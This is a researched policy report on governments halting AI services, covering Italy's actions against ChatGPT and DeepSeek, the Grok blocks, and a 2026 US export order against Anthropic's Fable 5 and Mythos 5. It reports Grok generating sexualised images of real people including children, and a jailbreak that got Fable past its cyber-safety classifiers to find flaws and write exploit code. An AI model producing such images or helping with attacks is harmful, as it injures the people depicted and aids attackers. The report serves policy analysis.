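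Even so, Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the halt with changing a product that hundreds of millions of people used. It argues that OpenAI would not have made the changes voluntarily, and that pressure from several European regulators also helped persuade AI companies to set up offices in the EU. The Garante later lost its case because OpenAI had opened an office there.

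### The fine and the Court of Rome

The Garante suspended its halt rather than cancelling it, and continued investigating. In November 2024 it decided to fine OpenAI €15 million and order a six-month information campaign. Among other grounds, it found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT without a legal basis, informed users poorly, lacked age checks and failed to report the March 2023 bug. It also found that OpenAI had never run the information campaign the Garante ordered in 2023. That condition fell due after ChatGPT was back in use, when the Garante had less leverage.

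OpenAI appealed, and in March 2025 the Court of Rome suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the Garante's decision because the Garante no longer had authority over the case. Ireland's regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU base on 15 February 2024, nine months before the fine (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before that date. Judge Damiana Colla disagreed, relying on European Data Protection Board guidance that a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless the original regulator has already made a final decision.

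Colla did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken the law. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) expects Ireland's regulator to take up that question. *Establish, Then Escape?*, a commentary by legal scholars, calls the court's reasoning unpersuasive and warns that it leaves a gap in enforcement during a product's launch. When the Garante received the ruling, it said it would need to read the court's reasons before deciding whether to appeal.

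The ruling shows that Italy would find it harder to repeat the 2023 halt, although the ruling did not concern the halt itself, which OpenAI had not challenged. OpenAI now has a lead authority in Ireland, so the Garante would have to persuade that authority to act or use Article 66, which would limit the Garante's order to three months.

### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

DeepSeek released its app worldwide on 15 January 2025. On 28 January the Garante asked the two Chinese companies behind it for information. They replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market, that the GDPR did not apply to them, and that they had removed the app from Italian app stores.

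On 30 January, two days after its first request, the Garante ordered the companies to stop processing the data of people in Italy. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) rejected their argument about the GDPR because the website still worked in Italy. It also found that DeepSeek stored users' data in China without the required safeguards, had appointed no representative in the EU, and had published its privacy policy only in English. The policy did not explain the legal basis for each use of personal data, and the companies had not answered the main questions in their reply.

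The order against DeepSeek was less clear than the one against ChatGPT about what would end the ban. The Garante called the ban "definitive" although it had not finished its investigation, and it listed no conditions for DeepSeek's return. It warned the companies of criminal penalties and fines if they disobeyed, but they had no offices outside China where Italy could easily enforce those penalties.

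The order does not seem to have closed the website. DeepSeek had already withdrawn the app when the Garante acted, and existing users could still log in to the site on the day of the order. On 10 December 2025, officials at Italy's competition authority, AGCM, used the chatbot and kept a record of the conversation. AGCM had been investigating whether DeepSeek adequately warned users that its answers could be false. It closed the case on 16 December after DeepSeek promised to add warnings in Italian and to show Italian terms of use to visitors from Italy (AGCM 2025). The Garante's order still forbade DeepSeek to process Italian users' data at that time.

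The order is probably still in force but largely ineffective against the website. In March 2026 Cross-Border Data Forum described the ban as continuing, and in August the Garante's web page for the order still listed no decision lifting it. ECC-Net Italia's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a consumer centre's notice from June, states that Italy let DeepSeek return after it corrected its practices, but it gives no date or decision and is probably wrong. Cross-Border Data Forum's description of DeepSeek as "effectively excluded" from Italy is true of the app, but AGCM's conversation shows that it is not true of the website.

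South Korea's halt was narrower, and DeepSeek cooperated more. The country's Personal Information Protection Commission recommended that DeepSeek suspend new downloads of the app while it improved its privacy practices. DeepSeek agreed, and app stores stopped offering the app on 15 February 2025. People who had already installed it could keep using it, and the website stayed open to everyone.

On 24 April the commission reported that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data to companies in China and the United States without the users' consent. DeepSeek had sent some of what users typed to an affiliate of ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. It had stopped sending this text earlier in the month, and it revised its privacy policy. Downloads resumed on 28 April, after a 72-day suspension.

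South Korea's non-binding request therefore produced more change than Italy's order, at least on paper. The South Korean commission could offer DeepSeek a way back into the app stores, while Italy's order didn't specify one. DeepSeek had also decided to cooperate with South Korea before the suspension and had appointed a representative there, but it denied that the Italian regulator had authority over it. A request works if the company wants something from the regulator, as Sarepta did from the FDA.

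Neither country stopped people from running DeepSeek's models on their own computers. The models are open-weight, so anyone can download their numerical parameters and run them on a suitable machine. datenschutz notizen's *Italian Data Protection Authority bans DeepSeek for Italian market* notes that the model and its code are free to use and modify. A company in Milan could put a copy on its own servers without sending any data to DeepSeek. The Italian order would not apply to that copy, because it covered only the data that DeepSeek's companies processed for their own service. The Milan company would still have to follow the GDPR. The United States later imposed a narrower ban, which barred DeepSeek from all federal systems, according to Punto Informatico's *Ban di DeepSeek in tutti i sistemi federali negli USA*.

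### The blocks on Grok

At the end of 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to edit photographs of real people to show them in bikinis or transparent clothes. Most of the people in the pictures were women, and some were children. Grok often complied and posted the results publicly. On 9 January 2026, X limited image generation in Grok's public replies to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of such images but did not address the problem.

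Indonesia's communications ministry blocked Grok on 10 January under a 2020 regulation that requires online services to keep prohibited content off their systems and lets the ministry cut off access to those that don't. Malaysia's communications regulator blocked Grok the next day under a 1998 communications law. It had sent notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January and found their replies inadequate because the companies relied mainly on users to report harmful images. The Philippines announced a block in mid-January. Its cybercrime agency worked with the telecommunications regulator, which could instruct internet providers to block Grok.

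These governments used their powers over internet content to order local internet providers to block access. Providers usually obey because they need the regulator's permission to operate. A privacy order under the GDPR is instead addressed to the company itself, so it works only if the company cooperates or can be punished. A similar blocking order to Italian providers could probably have made DeepSeek's website much harder to reach.

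But blocking is easy to get around. Anyone with a virtual private network, which routes a connection through another country, could still open Grok's website. People in Indonesia and Malaysia could still use Grok inside X, which neither country had blocked. The blocks probably mattered more as a public threat to X's business than as a way to stop people from using Grok.

On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit images of real people to put them in revealing clothing. The three governments then restored access at different times:

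- The Philippines did so after about a week, when xAI promised to remove the image-manipulation tools that had raised concerns about children.
- Malaysia did so on 23 January, after X confirmed that it had put safeguards in place.
- Indonesia did so on 1 February, after X sent a letter describing how it would prevent misuse. The ministry said it would restore the block if it found further violations.

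It is hard to say how much the blocks contributed to X's change. Britain, the European Commission and California were also pressing the company, and X probably cared more about those markets. The blocks at least let each of the three governments offer to restore access in return for a promise.

### The slower European investigations

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January, two days after Indonesia's block. It acted under the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content and remove it quickly. The act does not cover every chatbot, and Ofcom said it could not investigate xAI over images people made in Grok's separate app. The European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on large online platforms.

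Both investigations were still open when Indonesia lifted its block on 1 February. Britain's privacy regulator opened an inquiry into X and xAI two days later, and Ireland's opened one into X on 17 February.

European regulators were slow even though they had emergency powers. The Commission can impose interim measures under the Digital Services Act if users face serious harm, and Ofcom can ask a court to make internet providers block a service. Ireland, as X's lead authority, could have used the GDPR. It had done something similar in August 2024, when it asked the Irish High Court to stop X from training Grok on Europeans' public posts. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended the next month. The Cross-Border Data Forum describes this as the first time a lead authority used such powers over AI.

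X's announcement of 14 January gave European regulators a reason to wait, because an urgent order is harder to defend once a company says it has fixed the problem. A regulator that completes an investigation can also impose a large fine and require lasting changes throughout its territory, which the blocks could not do. Indonesia ended its block on the basis of a letter. An investigation does little, however, for people whose pictures are circulating while it continues.

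Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had shown in October 2025 that a European regulator could act faster against this kind of product. Punto Informatico's *Relazione annuale Garante Privacy* reports that it ordered the company behind Clothoff, an app that produces fake nude images from ordinary photographs, to provisionally stop processing personal data. A photograph of a recognisable person is personal data, so the GDPR applies to it.

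The EU also made lasting law without halting Grok first. Euronews' *Ue, entra in vigore il divieto di app che generano deepfake* reported on 2 December 2026 that an EU ban on apps that generate sexualised deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people) had taken effect. The Commission was asking Apple, Google and Meta how they kept such apps off their platforms. The ban took effect less than a year after the Grok images spread, which is fast for EU legislation. Pressure for the law continued without a halt and despite X's promises in January.

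### Whether privacy law addresses the danger

Critics often object that the Italian orders dealt with how companies handled data rather than what their models could do. Under privacy law, a regulator could stop a harmless chatbot over a poor privacy notice, but would have little basis for stopping one that helped people attack a power grid if the company handled personal data properly. Consumer law has a similar limit. BDK Advokati's *AI hallucinations as a consumer protection issue* (2025) cites the DeepSeek cases as a reminder that AI companies can face decisive legal challenges under general laws, but AGCM's case ended with better warnings.

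The Garante's reasons suggest that it sees data protection as also covering harm to people. Two of its four findings against ChatGPT concerned false statements about individuals and answers unsuitable for children. Its order of 11 April described the conditions as measures to protect the "rights and freedoms" of ChatGPT's users and of the people whose data was used to train the model.

Privacy regulators can also intervene before a model exists, earlier than most safety regulators could. In June 2024 Ireland's regulator persuaded Meta to pause its plans to train models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta resumed almost a year later with clearer notices, easier ways to object and technical safeguards for the data.

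This answers only part of the objection. Privacy law works reasonably well against harms to identifiable people, as in the Clothoff order. But the legal ground for a halt also determines what the company must do to end it. The Garante had promised to suspend its order once OpenAI met the seven conditions, even if some other regulator thought the model dangerous. The blocks on Grok addressed the actual danger more directly because governments could cite the images themselves, but governments could act only after people had made and shared those images.

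| Halt | Start | Length | Exit condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | 30 March 2023 | 29 days | Seven privacy measures, with two more due later |
| DeepSeek in Italy | 30 January 2025 | Apparently still in force, though the website remained reachable | None stated |
| DeepSeek downloads in South Korea | 15 February 2025 | 72 days | Better compliance with Korean privacy law |
| Grok in Indonesia | 10 January 2026 | 22 days | Written promises from X, with the block to return after further violations |
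| Grok in Malaysia | 11 January 2026 | 12 days | Confirmation from X that safeguards were in place |
| Grok in the Philippines | Mid-January 2026 | About a week | A promise to remove the image-manipulation tools |

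## The 2026 US order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

Governments have used privacy and content laws to halt chatbots within their own borders. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department instead used export-control law, which governs what companies may send abroad. It ordered Anthropic, an AI company in San Francisco, to keep foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone worldwide. General access returned after 19 days, and no court ruled on whether the order was lawful.

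### Three days from release to shutdown

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled experts, so Anthropic offered it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing flaws before attackers exploit them. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that could help with a cyberattack.

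Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about the planned release several times and officials had not objected. But officials already had doubts about how Anthropic chose its partners. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, relay a Washington Post report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for an earlier version of Mythos, and that Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. According to the same report, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out.

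Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, was testing Fable that week. Its researchers found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards, and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else, and then to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios.

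On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. According to a source at the company, at 1 pm Eastern time officials gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat that they did not describe. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then sent a letter, which arrived at 5:21 pm according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Both models were offline by about 10 pm.

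### Why an order about foreigners stopped everyone

In the letter, Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The restriction covered anyone who was neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, so it applied to a French engineer in Anthropic's own San Francisco office as well as one in Paris.

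The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed foreigners inside the United States, such as a student in Boston who uses the same campus network as her American classmates. Anthropic had only a few hours, which was too little time to ask hundreds of millions of users for passports.

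Reddie (2026) suggests in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that shutting out everyone may also have served a political purpose. Including American customers probably did help Anthropic, since they were more likely to complain to Washington. But the threat of criminal penalties is enough to explain the decision.

Mythos 5 is a slightly different case because Anthropic knew which organisations were using it. Anthropic might have kept the model available to American organisations, but their staff included foreign nationals. When Lutnick later restored access for some of these organisations, he specifically exempted their foreign employees.

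The order also cut off allies, including the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute lost access to both models while evaluating them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Anthropic's other models stayed available.

### The law behind the letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of civilian products that could also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations. These specify which goods, software and technology need a licence, and for which destinations and uses.

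BIS can add a restriction by publishing a rule or, more quickly, by sending an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a named item or transaction. The requirement takes effect immediately, without notice and comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of computer chips and chip-making equipment to China, and that broader public rules often followed. The letters resemble the emergency directives that the FAA sends to aircraft owners, except that the FAA publishes and explains its directives.

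Lutnick cited two provisions as authority for the licence requirement:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the 2018 act, allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a "military-intelligence" user or use in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

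The second provision fits the order badly. The risk that Chinese military intelligence could obtain Fable does not obviously justify denying access to Canadians. The government could have argued that a Chinese agent might use a Canadian's account, but according to News Times, Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported abilities give some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services. But it finds no precedent for using this ground to require a licence for every foreign person in the world.

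The first provision has no such list of countries, but it may require a slower procedure. Four House members asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice process that they believed the act requires before the department identifies a technology as "emerging". Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). He reasoned that an "is informed" letter is not a licensing decision, on which the State, Defense and Energy departments would have a say. His argument does not settle whether the emerging-technology provision requires its own process.

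According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the letter barred Anthropic from sending either model out of the United States, moving it from one foreign country to another, transferring it within a foreign country or releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States. Anthropic could apply for licences through the bureau's website. The restrictions had no expiry date and would last until BIS revised or withdrew them in another letter.

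The ban on releases inside the United States relies on the "deemed export" rule. When an American company gives controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. For example, if a chip company in Texas shows a controlled design to a Chinese engineer who works there, it has made an export to China even though the design never left the building. The rule makes sense for designs because an engineer who has studied one can take the knowledge home.

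### Whether answering a prompt exports anything

It is much less clear that the rule covers a chatbot. A user of Fable types a prompt and gets a reply over the internet, but the model's weights, the billions of numbers needed to run a copy, stay on the company's servers.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers three things that the government might be trying to control. Of these, the model weights fit most easily into export law, because they are the technology itself. But a control on weights would apply mostly to Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers needed to fix the problem, and would not reach ordinary users.

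The second candidate is the model's answers. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, which include some equipment and software for cyberattacks. Rozenshtein argues that a detailed answer about how to carry out an attack could therefore count as technology, and Anthropic would plainly have released it to the user.

The third is access to the running model, regardless of what the user asks it. Rozenshtein doubts that remote use counts as an export. He thinks the government could defend a ban on all access only as a precaution, by showing that Anthropic's safeguards did not reliably block the dangerous answers. Overall, he thinks the order had a plausible legal framework but rested on disputed facts.

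Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical. A deemed export requires a "release", and BIS said in a 2016 rule that a brief look at an item or "potential access" to technology does not necessarily count as one, since neither reveals the technology. A Fable user never sees the weights, the design or the source code. BIS had also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Mayer Brown points to three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick sent his letter. Companies have relied on them for the view that using software remotely is not an export.

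The essay also rejects the idea that each answer might be an export. Lutnick's letter named the two models, not any category of answer, and did not identify a controlled item that the answers would help someone build or use. Most of the answers it would have blocked did not exist yet, so at most the letter restricted potential access to them. These objections are convincing against Lutnick's order but weaker against the theory itself, because BIS could have named the controlled cyber tools and required a licence for answers that would help someone develop them. Anthropic could perhaps have met that requirement by improving its classifiers, and most people could have kept using Fable.

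The government could also argue that access to a model might gradually give away the technology through distillation, in which a rival developer sends the model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The Harvard essay compares this with a rule about ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and a computer runs a translated version called object code. Giving object code to a foreign person in the United States is not a deemed export, even though a skilled person can, with a lot of work, reconstruct the source code from it.

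The comparison is good but not decisive, because distillation is a real risk. Anthropic itself has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek have used it to copy abilities from Anthropic's models. But distillation requires huge numbers of questions, so the risk would justify limits on bulk use, not stopping a single Canadian programmer from asking Fable to check her code.

Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both treat the bill as a sign that existing law does not cover remote access. Legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power that an agency already has, but the bill suggests that existing law was unclear on this point.

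Other legal routes would also have had problems. The Biden administration had added model weights to the list of controlled items, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind that rule, and a control on weights would not have covered users anyway. The Treasury's sanctions already restrict some cloud services for Russia, but the sanctions statute protects "informational materials", and Fable's answers arguably qualify, according to the Harvard essay. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a research institute, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech.

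### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, a presidential adviser who had earlier led White House AI policy, gave the fullest version of the government's case. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way past the safeguards that kept Fable's users from Mythos's cyber abilities. Officials asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and he declined. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports Sacks's claim that the administration then acted reluctantly and wanted Fable back on the market as soon as possible.

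Sacks said the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling the vulnerability. Tom's Hardware also mentions a single-source Semafor report that the White House suspected a China-linked group of gaining access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this suspicion when they discussed the jailbreak.

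Anthropic said on 12 June that the technique had exposed a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. The company said the government had given it only verbal evidence. It also argued that no developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so a general policy of withdrawing models over one narrow fault would stop every new release in the industry.

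Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, published on 30 June 2026, gave more detail. In one case Fable had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, which the first statement had not mentioned. Anthropic tested older and smaller models on the same tasks. Several of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the flaws that Fable had found. Every model tested could produce the exploit demonstration, including Anthropic's own much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5.

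The two sides agreed that Amazon's researchers had got past a safeguard and that Anthropic had not withdrawn Fable when officials asked, but they disagreed about how much the researchers had gained. Anthropic tested this directly, though it had an obvious interest in the result. Katie Moussouris, the head of the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. The government published no evidence to the contrary. Anthropic therefore has the stronger case about this jailbreak, unless officials kept evidence secret.

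But the officials had reason to worry. Someone had found a gap in the safeguards within days of the release, and Anthropic expected that people would eventually find universal jailbreaks, which unlock a wide range of forbidden abilities at once. With one, any member of the public could use Fable much as Glasswing partners used Mythos. A halt might have been reasonable as a precaution while experts checked whether Amazon's technique led to anything worse. Lutnick did not make that argument in his letter, and Sacks made a stronger claim.

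The jailbreak also does not explain why the order covered Mythos 5. Mythos already had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic controlled the risk by choosing who could use it. Getting around Fable's classifiers did not make Mythos more dangerous in the hands of its existing users. The earlier argument over Anthropic's list of partners is probably a better explanation.

### What ended the halt

Amodei spent the first weekend trying to persuade officials by telephone, and Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday. Herrera and Nolan report that the two sides had reached an impasse by Tuesday 16 June. According to press reports, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts thought this was impossible with current methods, so the halt could have lasted indefinitely if the government had insisted on it.

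On 26 June Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but left the restrictions on Fable 5 unchanged. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, counts more than 100 American companies and federal agencies on the list. Lutnick found that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for them, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he also reserved the right to change the list at any time.

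The less protected model came back first because the government could check a list of organisations more easily than the public. Anthropic had followed the same sequence when it introduced the technology, starting with selected partners in April and releasing Fable in June.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then it had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets an answer from Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests than before, including some routine coding and debugging.

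The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that evaluates AI models, tested both the old and the new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. This is awkward for the government, because Kessler later pointed to CAISI when a congresswoman asked who had assessed the danger before the order. The researchers may have thought that the old safeguards were strong and that the remaining risk was still too high, but nobody outside the government can tell without a published assessment.

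Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, and to let officials test the safeguards before release. It agreed to report serious jailbreaks quickly, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry standard. None of this was needed to block Amazon's technique, so these promises look more like the terms of a settlement than part of the fix.

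It is hard to say how much each part mattered. Lutnick's letter of 12 June set no conditions for lifting the controls, and when he lifted them he cited only an evaluation of the risk that the models now posed. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was not immediately clear which changes had satisfied officials. By comparison, Italy's privacy regulator gave OpenAI seven conditions in 2023, and anyone could check whether the company had met them.

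Some informal control continued after the licence requirement ended. On 30 June, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which other Glasswing partners, in the US and abroad, could have Mythos 5.

### The lawsuit that no court decided

Anthropic complied with the order and did not sue, but one of its customers did. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove notes that open hostility with the administration could have interfered with the sale.

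Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, built on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, and it planned to seek an injunction in the meantime. It called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Legion argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also argued in its complaint that Fable and its answers were informational materials, which sanctions law protects.

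Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, and Legion dropped the case after access returned. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes one of the company's lawyers, who said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", a question no judge answered.

Legion could have continued the case, as the European airlines did after the DC-10 ban ended, by arguing that the government might do the same thing again. Lutnick had reserved the right to reimpose restrictions when he wrote on 26 June, which would have supported that argument. But a small software company has less reason than an airline to pay for years of litigation after it has got what it needs. Because the case ended without a ruling against BIS, the agency can use the same reasoning again.

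### Speed, evidence and the missing standard

The halt was among the fastest in this field's history, because Anthropic could turn off a hosted model without collecting anything from its users:

| Interval | Counting from | Counting to | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to halt | Release, 9 June | Letter, 12 June | 3 days |
| Time to halt | Jassy's warning, 11 June | Letter | 1 day |
| Compliance | Letter, 5:21 pm | Both models offline, about 10 pm | Under 5 hours |
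| Length of halt | Shutdown, 12 June | Mythos 5 approved for listed organisations, 26 June | 14 days |
| Length of halt | Shutdown | Fable 5 back in general use, 1 July | 19 days |

The FAA grounded the 737-9 just as quickly, but only after an accident. When the US issued this order, no one had reported an attack that used the jailbreak. The main attraction of a power like this is that a regulator can act before the damage, and one that waits for a cyberattack may be too late.

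The government handled evidence less well. Kessler told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Officials could hardly have completed a thorough evaluation of Amazon's findings between Thursday and Friday afternoon. They might have relied on earlier work, since Anthropic says the government helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, but then they could have raised their concerns before hundreds of millions of people had access.

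The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), which two Democratic and two Republican House members signed on 18 June, contains twelve questions for Lutnick. The members requested a reply by 26 June. They asked what evidence he had of a military-intelligence risk, when officials had first raised the problem with Anthropic, and whether the company had received the facts and a chance to respond. They also asked what would end the restrictions and who would decide. A company under an open-ended order needs answers to most of these questions on the first day.

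They also asked whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities. An administration official had given Axios a partial answer, saying other models did not reach the level of Mythos and so were not national security threats. This is a reasonable ground for treating Anthropic differently if the danger was the underlying model's full ability, but a poor one if the danger was what Amazon's researchers had obtained, because weaker models that could do the same stayed on sale.

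Some observers suspected that a grudge was behind the order, because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year. A California judge later ruled that the label was retaliation (Law360, *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*), but a divided appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Sacks denied that the export order was connected to the earlier disputes. The warnings from Amazon and other companies gave the government a separate reason to act, though not necessarily to act so broadly.

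A published standard would have made such suspicions easier to test. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two tests that the government could adopt. Under an incremental-risk test, officials would restrict a model only if it let an adversary do substantially more than existing tools allow. Under a capability test, they would restrict any model with a sufficiently sensitive ability, even if other available tools had the same ability.

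The incremental test would lead to fewer halts, but officials would need current, detailed knowledge of models around the world. The capability test is easier to apply but could cover almost every advanced model. Hoefer still thinks there is a serious argument for the capability test, because nobody can take an ability back once it has spread. Anthropic was in effect asking for the incremental test. Officials never said publicly which test they were using.

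Anthropic proposed a system for rating jailbreaks, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The system would score each jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily people can find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique would score low on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools. It might score high on how easily people can find it, because Moussouris said the researchers had asked the kinds of questions that software defenders ordinarily ask. The system would not determine how high a score justifies a halt, and companies that sell the models should not decide that alone.

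The government could also publish a standard under its existing powers. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could identify the technical features that worry it and put them in a temporary category of the export-control list. Every developer could then see whether a planned model would need a licence, and the same test would apply to all of them. This would not resolve the dispute over remote access.

Even without a standard, the order changed what other companies could expect from the government. According to Mayer Brown, another developer released its new models first to a small group of partners on 26 June because the government had asked it to. That request had no legal force. In July a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next company cooperate with its voluntary testing programme. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination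 of the models".

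## Powers that could halt an AI model now

No American statute in force in December 2026 lets an official switch off an AI model simply because it is dangerous. The government has to use a power that Congress wrote for another purpose, as Lutnick did with his "is informed" letter in June. The Commerce Department can send another letter at any time, but that letter would again depend on the disputed view that using a hosted model counts as an export. European Union law lets officials withdraw a model from sale, though they have had the main powers only since August 2026.

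LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 survey of American law, examined whether the government could track and license advanced AI without new legislation and concluded, in short, that it could not. A halt of a few weeks needs much less legal support than a permanent licensing system, but most of the legal weaknesses the survey identified affect halts too.

### The Defense Production Act

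The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct private industry for "national defense", a term whose meaning Congress has repeatedly widened. Under Title I, the government can make a company put certain contracts ahead of its other work. It can also allocate materials, services and facilities, but it must find that a material is scarce and essential to defence before controlling its general distribution to civilians.

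These powers are for getting things made, so using them to stop a model would take some ingenuity. LawAI suggests that the government could allocate scarce chips only to developers that meet safety conditions, or order a developer to give other work priority over a dangerous model. For example, an order might require a company to run a defence project on the computers that normally serve its chatbot. The Commerce Department already has regulations for priority orders, so it could probably issue one within days. The order could last until the department withdrew it, but a judge might well ask whether the defence project was only an excuse.

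Such an order has little precedent. LawAI describes the allocation power as unused since the Cold War, although the Federal Emergency Management Agency relied on it in April 2020 to keep masks and gloves from leaving the country. In 2023, President Joe Biden used a different part of the act, Title VII, to make AI developers report their safety tests, but President Trump rescinded that order in 2025. A shutdown fits the act less well than compulsory testing of a model before release, and Ball and Frazier (2026) argued in *Kicking the Tires*, a few weeks before the June halt, that even such testing does not fit neatly into any part of it.

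Most of the act also expires unless Congress renews it, and the renewal that LawAI described ran only to September 2025. Officials still treated the act as available in February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic. He wanted to force the company to supply its model without restrictions, which is closer to the act's original purpose than a halt would be.

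Section 708, which does not expire with the rest, may be more useful. It lets companies make voluntary agreements for national defence with the president's approval, and gives them a defence against antitrust suits for carrying out those agreements. LawAI lists a joint pause in training as one possible agreement. Such a pause could cover models that nobody outside the companies has seen, but the companies would have to consent, and negotiating it would probably take longer than writing an order.

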